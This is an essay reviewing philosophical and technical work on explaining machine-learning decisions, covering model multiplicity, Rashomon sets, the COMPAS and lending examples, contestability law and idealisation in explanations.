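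Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts. They could not inspect its formula, so they trained models to reproduce its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A model counted as good if its loss was no more than about 10% above that of a reference model. Scrambling race and sex multiplied the good models' loss by 1.00 to 1.56, while scrambling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61. Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one good model relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does. If so, COMPAS's reliance lies within these ranges, and race and sex play at most a modest role in its scores.

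A separate range for each feature hides how features substitute for one another. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) plot each good model as a point that records its reliance on all the features, and the points form a cloud. They studied 7,214 defendants from the same county, this time predicting who would reoffend within two years. Some good logistic regression models did not rely on race at all. In those that relied on it most, with a reliance ratio near 1.05, the ratio for prior criminal history was between 1.025 and 1.075. In other good models the ratio for criminal history reached 1.13, and these models relied less on race. Along the edge of the cloud, a model that relies less on criminal history has to rely more on race to keep the same accuracy. Dong and Rudin found no such trade-off between criminal history and age.

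One of their thought experiments shows how such a trade-off could arise. Suppose that people who have committed a crime are more likely to commit another, whatever their age or race, but that courts are more likely to convict people who are young or Black. Age, race and recorded convictions then all carry information about past crimes, and a good model could rely mainly on any of them. An analyst who happened to fit the model that relies on race might wrongly conclude that reoffending depends on race. Conversely, Hancox-Li concludes from the real data that one good model that gives race little importance does not show that race is unimportant.

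The Rashomon set may itself depend on which data happened to be sampled. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples from one artificial dataset of 124 cases and found all the good models for each, which numbered from ten to over ten thousand. Some good models in one resample ignored a feature that every good model in another relied on. Donnelly and colleagues therefore calculate how a feature's importance is distributed across the good models in each resample, then average these distributions, so that models that are good in many resamples count for more. In simulations where they knew the true process, intervals from this method contained the true importance about 95% of the time, while each alternative method almost always missed it for at least one feature.

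They then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in 14,614 infected cells. The top result was LINC00486, a gene that earlier studies had not connected with HIV. Its importance was above zero with a probability of 78.4%. Model class reliance could not distinguish it from an irrelevant gene in 96.2% of resamples. Donnelly and colleagues call the gene necessary for good models, but that is too strong, because about a fifth of the probability falls on good models that gain nothing from it. The result better supports their other suggestion, that the gene deserves further study.

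Other researchers pool explanations of single decisions, or explanations in words. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) combines Shapley values from many good models to avoid the bias of relying on the final one. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) uses three language-model agents. One writes an explanation, another makes predictions from it, and the third revises the instructions to align the explanations and predictions. The system combines explanations that support prediction about equally well. It predicted customer departures, patient survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform better than standard models did. Li calls an explanation "faithful" when it is close to the true relationships in the data, rather than to a particular model.

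Li also simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four independent features, and trained five types of model that all predicted the scores with low error. By Shapley value, all five ranked credit inquiries first and credit history second, matching the true formula. Two of the five reversed the order of the other two features, whose true values were nearly tied at 25 and 24. The models therefore disagreed only where the true values were close, as one would expect from Hancox-Li's argument. However, the simulation had no correlated or missing features.

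### Models that share their data

Models trained on the same dataset may not be independent enough for the argument to work. Hancox-Li acknowledges that independence is complex and leaves open how independent the models in a Rashomon set are. A common source of error changes the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose again that three methods each have a 27% chance of failing, but that there is a 20% chance of a fault in their shared data that would make them all fail together. The chance that all three are wrong is then about 20% instead of 2%, and adding more methods will never bring it below 20%.

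If the lending example includes recording errors, all the good models can agree on a misleading explanation. Suppose the lender's income figures contain random errors with a standard deviation of half a unit, while its account histories are accurate. The best weighted sum now has a coefficient of about 0.86 for recorded income and 1.02 for account history. Within the same tolerance of 0.2, account history's coefficient runs from 0.27 to 1.78, so every good model gives applicants a higher score for a good account history. Yet account history still makes no difference to repayment once true income is fixed. It improves the models' predictions only because it contains information about true income that the recorded figures lack. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the lender more confident in the mistaken conclusion that account history itself affects repayment.

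Hancox-Li could answer that the models have still found a real pattern. Account history does help to predict repayment from these records, and the argument counts such proxy relationships as real. That is a fair answer, but it limits what the models' agreement can support. An applicant would be wrong to take their unanimous explanation as proof that a better account history makes people repay.

Fisher and colleagues found a similar problem when every candidate model has the wrong shape. They generated outcomes from curved relationships and used linear models to estimate how much the true relationship relied on each feature. Their ranges were reliable up to a moderate amount of curvature and failed beyond it. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the ranges narrowed around a biased result. Resampling does not remove this kind of error either. The cells in the HIV study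 came from only two donors, so resampling them cannot show whether a third donor's cells would point to the same genes.

Some philosophers doubt that robustness provides evidence even in theoretical science. They argue that agreement between models built from assumptions adds no observations. Hancox-Li replies that machine-learned models are built from data. This answers the objection, but the models share the same data, which is the main reason to doubt that they are independent.

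Defenders of the view can ask for agreement across separately collected datasets, different measurements and different families of models. Parikh describes a 2025 extension of Donnelly and colleagues' work that allows for unobserved features when it sets bounds on importance. Despite the objection, agreement within a single dataset still has a more limited use, because it shows that an explanation does not depend on which of the good models somebody happened to pick. That removes the problem of arbitrary selection, even if faults in the data remain.

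### Which models count as good

Agreement also depends on the tolerance, which is how far a model's error may exceed the lowest possible error before the model is excluded from the set. In the lending example, a tolerance of 0.76 admits the model 1.8·x₂, which ignores income. Any larger tolerance admits models that count a high income against applicants, so the models no longer agree about income. The error of 1.8·x₂ is 4.76, which is 19% above the lowest possible but far below the 8 that comes from ignoring both features. A developer could defend a tolerance on either side of 0.76.

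The ranges shrink with the square root of the tolerance, so halving a range requires cutting the tolerance to a quarter of its value. At any tolerance above zero, account history's coefficient is positive in some good models and negative in others. Someone who holds this view can therefore limit how large the effect of account history might be, but can never establish that account history has no effect.

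One reply is to derive the tolerance from the data. Suppose a model counts as good if its error is within two standard errors of R's on a test set. The tolerance is then about 0.7 with 100 borrowers and about 0.006 with 10,000. In the larger sample, account history's coefficient must lie within about 0.18 of zero. This rule is harder to manipulate than a round number such as 10%, but it suits only people who want to learn about repayment. A lender may have good practical reasons to consider a slightly less accurate model, so its list of acceptable models will be longer.

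A feature's importance can also depend on the family of models. In the recidivism data, age was more important than gender for the logistic regression models, but less important for decision trees that used up to four features. Comparing several families would reveal such differences, but when Donnelly and colleagues published their method, researchers could compute full Rashomon sets only for decision trees, linear models and close relatives of linear models.

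### Consensus and the model in use

A summary of many models may not describe any model that decided a case. As the auditor's example showed, averaging P's and Q's attributions gives the explanation for R, which the lender may never have trained. Statements that are true of every good model avoid this problem. If P is one of those models, they are true of P too, so "your low income counted against you" is both robust and faithful. But that statement doesn't mention that P deducted a point for account history, which the auditor needed to know.

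When people are likely to take the deployed model's explanation as a statement about the world or as a justification, Hancox-Li proposes that it come with a summary of the alternatives. The lender could tell the refused applicant that its model took off one point for low income and one for a poor account history. It could add that other models of similar accuracy would all have refused the loan, but would have treated account history differently or ignored it. This would show that the finding about account history depends on the choice of model, while the finding about income does not. The applicant may still want to know why the lender chose that model.

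## The view that a decision needs reasons for using that model

An applicant who asks why the lender chose a model wants a good reason for deciding by that rule, and a correct description of the rule does not provide one. Suppose a lender refused everyone whose surname begins with M. "Your surname begins with M" would fully and correctly explain how the rule led to the refusal, but the applicant could still complain that the lender had given no good reason for using the rule. On this view, an explanation of a decision is incomplete until it includes the lender's reasons for using the model.

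Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas connected explanation with justification in 2018. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) illustrates their argument with a loan applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved the chance of getting one. That clashes with what most people believe about lending, so the applicant suspects that something is wrong with the model. The explanation is useful as evidence about whether the lender should be using the model.

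### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, lenders and employers rarely leave important decisions to one person's discretion. They use formal procedures, with recorded criteria and some opportunity to object, and a model replaces those procedures. The chapter therefore rejects the argument that models can be inscrutable because people are too, and nobody expects a loan officer to account for every thought. It quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to error. The chapter concludes that when the stakes are high, even a private firm owes some justification for its rule out of respect for the people affected, and that the chance to try another firm does little to reduce that duty.

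Accuracy seems to justify using a trained model, but only if no other model is equally accurate. A committee may struggle to say why it gave income a certain weight, whereas a trained model gives each feature whatever weight best predicts repayment. If the lender cares about repayment, every weight seems to have a reason behind it. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that this defence tacitly assumed that only one model achieved the highest accuracy. Because P and Q are equally accurate, accuracy cannot justify choosing one over the other.

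A second applicant has an income 0.4 standard deviations below average and an account history 0.4 above. P gives this applicant a score of 0, R gives −0.8 and Q gives −1.6. The threshold is −1, so P and R accept the applicant and Q refuses. If the features are normally distributed, P and Q reach different decisions about roughly 12% of all applicants. A lender that deployed Q could truthfully tell the second applicant that income lowered the score by 1.2 points and account history by another 0.4. But any reason it gave for using Q, such as its low error, would apply equally to P, which would have accepted the applicant.

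The first applicant, at (−1, −1), has a milder version of the same complaint. All the good models refuse the application, but improving account history would reverse the decision under P and not under Q. Black and colleagues point out that someone can accept an explanation as valid and still ask why the lender didn't choose an equally accurate model that made the refusal easier to reverse.

In an older study of 500,000 credit files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as evidence of arbitrary assessment. Black and colleagues think that if the bureaus hold similar information and their models are about equally accurate, much of the gap probably comes from differences between those models. The figures alone cannot confirm this, since bureaus with different records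 would also produce different scores.

### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman doubt that the second applicant has a moral complaint. They consider what a refused person might mean by calling a decision arbitrary. If it means "unpredictable", applicants have no general right to a predictable lender. A lender that announces its criteria and then ignores them may wrong the people who relied on the announcement, but that is more like breaking a promise. If it means "not bound by rules", the charge fails, because a model is a rule and gives the same output for the same input.

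That leaves "unreasonable", and Creel and Hellman ask whose interests a reasonable decision has to serve. If it has to serve society's or the applicant's, the real complaint is that the lender neglected a duty to society or to the applicant, not that the decision was arbitrary. They adopt the remaining sense, in which a decision is arbitrary if it is unreasonable given the decision maker's own interests. Every method makes mistakes, so one mistake about one person doesn't meet this definition. The complaint has to be about the method's overall results and rest on evidence that the lender could have had. The applicant is then claiming that the lender owed applicants a duty to pursue its own profits competently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty.

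A lender wrongs people when it refuses them because of their race. But race sometimes correlates with what the lender wants to know, so a racist rule can serve the lender's aims. Such a rule isn't arbitrary, so it must be wrong for another reason.

The second applicant might object instead that Q treats like cases differently. Q accepts someone at (−0.4, −0.4), who has the same income and is therefore equally likely to repay, despite a worse account history. Creel and Hellman reply that people are alike only relative to some purpose. If Q separates two applicants who are equally likely to repay, it predicts repayment less well than it could, which is a complaint Creel and Hellman have already rejected.

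Creel and Hellman judge the case differently when many firms use the same rule. An applicant refused by one lender can try another, but if every lender uses Q, the second applicant cannot borrow at all. Exclusion from a whole area of life, such as credit or employment, is harmful enough to need a justification. A rule that does not serve the firms' own aims has no justification, and even serving those aims may not be enough. Creel and Hellman think this situation is realistic. More than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screening provider in 2021, and competing firms that train on the same data may well exclude the same people.

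Their remedy is to draw a model at random from the good ones for each decision. If three lenders each pick at random from the ellipse of good lending models, each has about a 34% chance of picking one that refuses the second applicant. All three would refuse that applicant only about 4% of the time, but random selection would not help the first applicant.

Black and colleagues object that US credit laws seem designed to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant has other lenders. Creel and Hellman answer that a duty to explain can expose the use of race, show people what to improve and help them correct their records, and that none of these purposes requires the decision rule to be well founded.

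The two sides also differ in what they are judging, since Q itself serves the lender's aims well enough not to be arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, while Black and colleagues object to the unconsidered choice between Q and P. They cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to a particular model over an equally accurate one, and they add that nobody has to be condemned to a particular prediction either. If Kim is right, the second applicant cannot demand P. But looking for a reason to prefer one model takes the lender little effort, and the loan may matter a great deal to the applicant, which supports a modest duty to look.

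### Reasons for the learning method

A lender can also defend the method that produced its model. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* examines how far such a defence can rest on epistemic reasons, which bear on whether the predictions will be true. The paper responds to Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, which starts from the fact that data alone never determine which general rule to infer from them, so every learning method needs further assumptions. Johnson argues that social and political values shape the choice of assumptions, even apparently neutral ones such as a preference for simplicity. In one of Johnson's examples, drug trials treated the male metabolism as standard, and women then took too high a dose of a sleeping drug.

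Sterkenburg divides a learning algorithm into a general learning rule and a set of assumptions about the particular subject. The best-known rule, empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the lowest training error. A theorem shows that if the family of candidate models is not too complex and the cases are independent draws from one distribution, then with a large enough training set the rule will very probably pick a model whose true error is close to the lowest in the family. This holds for any distribution, so it is a reason to use the rule for loans, medical scans or anything else that meets the conditions.

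The theorem doesn't cover which family to choose. No-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does well under every possible distribution, so the developer has to make assumptions. Sterkenburg argues that such assumptions can have epistemic motives too, as when a lender picks weighted sums because it believes repayment rises steadily with income.

Some choices are also made for practical reasons. Theorists assume independent draws partly because this makes the mathematics easier. When Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes, they needed a measure of error that their training method could handle, and it could not handle a simple count of mistakes. Sterkenburg concludes that developers cannot avoid practical and social judgements, but that we can accept this without denying that they also have good epistemic reasons.

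Those reasons don't settle the lender's choice between P and Q, because the theorem guarantees a model close to the best and the two are equally close. Sterkenburg borrows a distinction between motivating reasons, which actually moved somebody to act, and justifying reasons, which count in favour of the act. The lender's motivating reason for using P was that it finished training first. P's low error is a justifying reason, but the same reason supports using Q equally well.

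This matters more for the second applicant than for the first. The lender can justify refusing the first by pointing out that every good model would have done so, even if it can't justify the points that P took off for account history. The second applicant's loan depends on the choice of model, for which the lender has no reason.

### What an explanation can prove about a refusal

A well-justified model can still be wrong about somebody, so Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate justifying a model from contesting a decision. Justification concerns the use of the model for everyone and depends on its track record. Developers and institutions have to provide that evidence, because applicants cannot be expected to run statistical audits. When someone contests a past decision about them, however, they have to find the mistake themselves.

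Freiesleben and colleagues hold lenders to their own standards and distinguish two ways for a decision to be wrong. It can be wrong about what the person will do, or about what the recorded features support. In the lending example, the second applicant's expected repayment is −0.8, which is above the threshold, so the features support a loan and Q's refusal is wrong in the second sense. With normally distributed noise, though, about 46% of people with these features would repay less than −1, so even a lender that reads the features perfectly will misjudge what many people will do.

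They then show that even an applicant who combines common explanation methods with sound intuitions can usually prove only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near their case.

Counterfactuals can clash with the intuition that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and found an applicant whom it refused for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for 1,382. If both requests merit the same decision, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the applicant can't tell which. The refusal may be correct and the acceptance a mistake. (The tree was also a poor model. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, and accepting everyone would have achieved 70%.)

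In an artificial example, each person has one feature x between 0 and 1, the chance of repayment equals x, and the lender should accept people above 0.5. The model's estimate of that chance rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0, so the model accepts everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It correctly refuses someone at 0.2, but the nearest counterfactual is just above 0.25, where the model wrongly accepts people.

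LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs around a case, can clash with the intuition that more of a good thing should not lower a score. At x = 0.6 in the same example, LIME gives the feature a coefficient of −2, although the true chance of repayment rises with x. The model's estimates there are badly wrong. For someone at x = 0.55, it estimates a 0.9 chance of repayment when the true chance is 0.55. Yet every decision within 0.1 of x = 0.6 is correct. The proof also requires LIME to fit the model closely, with a squared error smaller than the variance of that feature's term in the weighted sum.

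The first applicant could face this problem under Q, where a better account history lowers the score. Anyone who correctly believes that a good account history never makes repayment less likely can infer that some of Q's scores are inaccurate. The refusal is still correct, because the applicant's expected repayment is −2.

Anchors are short lists of conditions that almost guarantee a model's decision for nearby cases. They can conflict with someone's view of what is sufficient for a loan or a refusal. In the artificial example, the model accepts everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, which conflicts with the sound rule that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan. The conflict shows that the model is wrong to accept people just below 0.5, but not that it is wrong to accept someone at 0.55. This limit applies only when the rule doesn't cover the person. If an applicant meets conditions that really are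 sufficient for a loan and the model refuses, the refusal is wrong, and the applicant doesn't need an Anchor to show it.

### When good models disagree about a case

Freiesleben and colleagues think that disagreement among the good models gives an applicant much stronger grounds. Suppose the lender draws 40 models at random from the ellipse, and 26 accept the second applicant while 14 refuse. (This is about the split to expect, given that 34% of the ellipse refuses.) Their theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that a randomly drawn model decides the case wrongly:

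chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that accept, share of models that refuse).

Either acceptance or refusal is correct. If acceptance is correct, the 14 models that refuse are wrong, which is 35% of the models. If refusal is correct, the 26 that accept are wrong, which is 65%. The lender doesn't know which decision is correct, but at least 35% of its models are wrong either way.

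The theorem assumes that the recorded features are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to think its own model is better than the others. It also assumes that one selection process produced the models at random, so Freiesleben and colleagues define the Rashomon set by that process instead of by error alone. Small samples make the estimate too low. If exactly half of all good models refused an applicant, samples of 40 models would give an average estimate of 0.44 instead of 0.5.

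The bound is the smaller of two shares, so it can never exceed one half. It would also be 0.35 if 26 models refused the applicant and 14 accepted, although the refusal would then be the majority decision. It measures the risk in the lottery that gave the lender its model, not the probability that a particular refusal is wrong, and it doesn't indicate which decision is right. The estimate is zero when all 40 models agree, even though they may all be making the same mistake.

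Freiesleben and colleagues say that this kind of evidence can be enough to overturn a decision. The theorem better supports reviewing the decision than overturning it, since reversing every refusal with a bound of 0.35 would sometimes mean siding with the minority of models. They also recommend that lenders tell applicants how the models split and draw the models without regard to the applicant's features. Otherwise a lender could pick 40 models that agree.

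Two other kinds of evidence do not depend on there being many good models. One is an error in the records. If the second applicant's income should have been −0.1, correcting it raises Q's score to −0.7, and Q accepts. To find such errors, people need to see their data and try other values. Huang and Grote likewise suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, because the ones a firm supplies are an inefficient way to detect faulty data.

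The other is evidence that the model doesn't take as an input. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system for allocating home care that asked whether a person had any foot problems. An assessor recorded none for an amputee. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the models are as good as their features allow and the two kinds of mistake count equally. But the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

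### How often medical models disagree

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured predictive multiplicity in medical imaging. They trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of image, including chest X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasounds, with 50 networks for each combination of dataset and network design. Each set of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They counted a case as unstable if even one of the 50 disagreed with the others. The share of unstable cases ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. If only one model disagreed, the bound would be just 0.02, so many of these cases may be much less contentious than the second applicant's.

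The models may also not be equally valid. Accuracy within one ultrasound group varied by up to 16 percentage points, but the test set had only 156 images, and a cautious statistical test found no significant difference between the models. Of the 1,000 models in the main experiments, that test distinguished only two from the best in their group. A second, more sensitive test compares two models image by image. In one group trained on abdominal CT scans, it left only 12% of the other models indistinguishable from the best one. Some of the multiplicity would therefore disappear with larger test sets or more sensitive tests.

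Better models can also disagree with each other less often. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a small and a large version of one network. The larger version raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% on retinal scans and from 84.7% to 89.1% on breast ultrasounds. The share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 percentage points, respectively. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement hardly changed. Black and colleagues had argued that more complex models may disagree more, because a more intricate decision boundary can shift in more places.

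### Rules, votes and abstentions

Black and colleagues want developers to supply the missing justification by deciding in advance what else they require of a model. They call this list of requirements a meta-rule. A lender might require that a model be more than 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and recognise reliable borrowers from different groups at nearly equal rates. The lender would record its reasons for each requirement and the limits of time and money that kept it from searching further. An applicant or regulator could then judge whether the search was reasonable.

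Several models will usually pass, and Black and colleagues describe three ways to proceed. The lender can combine the models' decisions by vote, choose a model at random for each applicant, or choose one at random for everybody. The second applicant gets the loan if the models' decisions are combined by vote, and has a 26 in 40 chance of getting it if a model is chosen for each applicant. Black and colleagues consider choosing at random justifiable if the developer adopts this method deliberately and explains why, so their position is close to Creel and Hellman's in practice.

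Voting has another advantage in the lending example. The ellipse is symmetrical around R, so a majority of all the good models always agrees with R, even if the lender never trained R. This isn't guaranteed in other cases. A vote also doesn't help the first applicant, who wants to know whether account history counted, because the 40 models agree on the refusal but use 40 different formulas to reach it.

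A more cautious option is to use the models' decision only when they all agree. Lockfisch and colleagues combined two, five or ten networks into groups that abstained unless they were unanimous. Two groups of equal size generally agreed with each other more often than two single networks did, and were correct on a larger share of the cases they decided. On breast ultrasounds, however, agreement fell for one network design at every group size, and for another with groups of five and ten. The comparison leaves out cases where either group abstained.

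A drawback of abstention is that people must decide the remaining cases. This may help the second applicant, because a loan officer can consider facts that no model was given. But models can also agree unanimously and be wrong. All the networks misclassified some of the chest X-rays in the same way, and a group of them was as confident in those errors as any single network.

### What the law requires

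Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. As Huang and Grote quote it, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that "decision" has a broad meaning in credit scoring. Researchers have mostly read the article as supporting a right to an explanation that helps people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the Court's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet* (C-203/22) in connection with this reading.

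Freiesleben and colleagues think the article goes further. The right to express a point of view fits their proposal that applicants should be able to submit new evidence. They also argue that an explanation should include how uncertain the decision was, which a lender could show by reporting how many of the good models would approve the applicant and how many would reject them. They support this argument with Recital 71, an explanatory passage under which firms should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. They acknowledge that this is an interpretation, and the recital mentions errors but not alternative models.

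US credit law, as Black and colleagues described it in 2022, separates explanation from justification more sharply. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to give reasons when they turn somebody down. A lender has to justify how it decides only if it is accused of disparate impact, meaning that its rule disadvantages a protected group even if it doesn't consider group membership. It must then show that the practice "meets a legitimate business need", which lenders often do by showing that their model predicts default reasonably well. P and Q predict equally well, so the lender could defend either model this way, and the second applicant still wouldn't learn why it used Q.

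## The view that the purpose decides what counts as an explanation

Suppose an engineer at the lender and the second applicant both ask why Q refused the loan. The engineer is looking for a software fault and is satisfied to learn that Q computes 3·x₁ − x₂ and that the result was −1.6. The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was fair, and the same answer barely helps. The pragmatic view of explanation holds that both standards are legitimate, because an explanation answers a particular person's question and its quality depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer.

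*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts two definitions of explanation. A non-pragmatic theory defines an explanation as the correct answer to a question, while a pragmatic theory defines it as a good answer to give to a particular audience. On the pragmatic theory, a correct answer can be a bad one if the audience can't follow it. Pragmatic theories tend to be held together with pluralism, the position that one phenomenon can have several explanations.

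### Simplified models as kits

Many post-hoc methods fit a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one and present the simple model as an explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, think this practice is closer to scientific modelling than to explaining. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows where it fails can use it to work out what would happen in many situations. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly describe a simplified model as a "do it yourself kit" that lets a trained user answer what-if questions without help.

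The user has to know the kit's limits. Suppose the lender gives its loan officers the formula 2.1·x₁, the best approximation to Q that uses income alone. If the features are normally distributed, it reproduces about 94% of Q's decisions. A loan officer could use it to estimate how much a pay rise would help a typical applicant. But it gives the second applicant a score of −0.84, which is above the threshold of −1, so the officer would wrongly expect Q to grant the loan. The kit fails for people whose income and account history diverge, and the officer can't tell this from the formula.

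Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore doubt that simplified models are much use to the people a system makes decisions about. They draw on Tim Miller's review of how people explain things to one another, which describes everyday explanations as contrastive (why this and not that?), selective (one or two causes out of many) and social (part of an exchange in which the listener can ask for more). Counterfactuals fit this pattern, and a developer can compute them from the model without approximation error. But each one describes only one alternative case, which may be irrelevant to what the person wants to know.

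They also point out that the lender may want the applicant's trust, while the applicant wants to find out whether there are grounds to object. This difference in purpose gives the lender a motive to cherry-pick. Mittelstadt and colleagues would like explanation to become a dialogue in which people can challenge the decision as well as learn about it.

### The argument from idealisation

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that explanations should aim at understanding and do not all have to be strictly true, which Páez considers impossible for many machine-learned models. On this view, an approximation can succeed if it helps people understand the model.

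Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends approximations against the charge that they are mere rationalisations. Critics point out that a simplified model computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives a different result, and they conclude that it probably can't provide much understanding of the original. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because many scientific models have the same defects.

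The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules did not interact. They do, but the interactions hardly affect the result at low pressure and high temperature. Biologists use a more extreme idealisation to explain how vampire bats could evolve to feed regurgitated blood to bats that failed to find a meal. They treat the behaviour as a repeated game between two players, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No bat population is like that, but the model lets biologists see that returning favours benefits a bat in the long run, a pattern that the detail in a realistic model might obscure.

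Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealisations. Fleisher lists three ways in which they help:

- They make a model simple enough to follow.
- They flag what makes no difference, often by setting it to zero.
- They suppress some real influences so that people can concentrate on the ones they care about.

Fleisher argues that LIME's explanations can do all three. Its weighted sums are easy to follow, set unimportant features to zero, and cover only small changes to the input. In one well-known case, LIME revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Developers learned something true and important about the classifier from the weighted sum, even though the classifier didn't work that way.

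A critic could reply that the false parts of an idealisation don't explain anything. The formula 2.1·x₁ is informative because Q's scores follow income closely, and assuming that account history has no effect only makes the formula shorter. That seems right to me about the lending case, but it hardly weakens Fleisher's argument, which requires only that a partly false model can help people understand. Fleisher also argues only against rejecting all approximations in principle, and concedes that methods such as LIME and SHAP often disagree and that successful uses may still be rare.

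Fleisher makes the same comparison with science as Mittelstadt and colleagues but reaches the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about who receives the explanation. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows roughly when it fails, but a loan applicant doesn't know even roughly when Q fails.

### Telling an idealisation from a deception

Some idealisations fail. To save computation, a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. The assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses this case to argue that falsehood alone cannot be the problem, because the ideal gas law is false too. Sullivan proposes checking four things:

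1. The explanation's purpose suits the situation.
2. The type of idealisation is justified for that purpose.
3. The explanation passes a test that captures the aims of that type of idealisation.
4. The people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits.

Sullivan bases possible tests for the second and third checks on the philosopher Michael Strevens's account, on which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Under the "map" rule, the simplified model must give the same output as the original for every input. Under the "elimination" rule, removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant must not change the original model's decision. Either rule can be relaxed so that it only has to hold with some minimum probability.

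Suppose the lender uses Q and tells each refused applicant, "Your income was too low." The corresponding formula, 2.1·x₁, fails the strict map rule but passes a relaxed one with a minimum of 90%. Passing a relaxed rule is weak evidence that a formula describes the model correctly, though. P reproduces about 88% of Q's decisions, while the best explanation method in a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites approached 85%. But using P to explain Q would get the effect of account history backwards.

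The elimination rule is more revealing, but Q can't score an applicant without an account history, so "removing" the history means substituting another value. Mittelstadt and colleagues raise the same difficulty about salaries, since nobody can say which other salary is the right comparison. The choice of substitute doesn't change the result for the first applicant, but it reverses the result for the second.

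| Account history given to Q | First applicant, income −1 | Second applicant, income −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own | −2, refused | −1.6, refused |
| The average for all applicants | −3, refused | −1.2, refused |
| The average for people with that income | −2.1, refused | −0.84, accepted |

For the first applicant, "your income was too low" leaves out something that made no difference to the refusal, so it passes the test. For the second, it passes only if we compare their account history with the average for all applicants. Most people would probably ask why Q refused them and not others with the same income, and the true answer is that their account history was too good. The pragmatic view is useful here because the test has no definite result until somebody says which question the explanation answers.

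What an explanation may leave out also depends on its purpose. Under Q, raising income by just over a third of a unit would secure the first applicant's loan if account history stayed the same. This describes Q exactly, but as advice it leaves out the possibility that people who earn more also pay their bills on time. If each extra unit of income improved account history by 0.9, Q's score would rise by only 2.1 per unit, and the applicant would need nearly half a unit. Someone who followed the original advice would then be refused again. Sullivan stresses that advice must be accurate about the world as well as the model, and finds that most methods for generating it include no attempt to represent how the features affect one another.

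Advice may, however, omit the main reason for a decision. If the biggest factor was something the applicant can't change, such as age, a lender can still usefully suggest paying off a debt. Sullivan considers this legitimate as long as the lender makes clear that it is advice and not the reason for the refusal. By the same standard, "your income was too low" becomes deceptive if the lender offers it to the second applicant to help them decide whether to object. It hides that Q lowers scores for good account histories, which is what the applicant would most want to challenge.

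Sullivan concludes that popular feature attributions and counterfactuals often fail as idealisations of this type. One remedy is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of molecular bonds for different purposes. For example, researchers found that an attack designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But somebody would have to decide how to combine conflicting results, and seeing several explanations at once can confuse people, so Sullivan thinks the approach may suit auditors better than the public.

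### Whether explanation is the right demand

If an explanation is good only because it serves a purpose, something else might serve that purpose better. Krishnan (2020) draws this conclusion in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. On this view, people who insist on an interpretation mistake one possible solution for the problem, which makes it easier to overlook other solutions.

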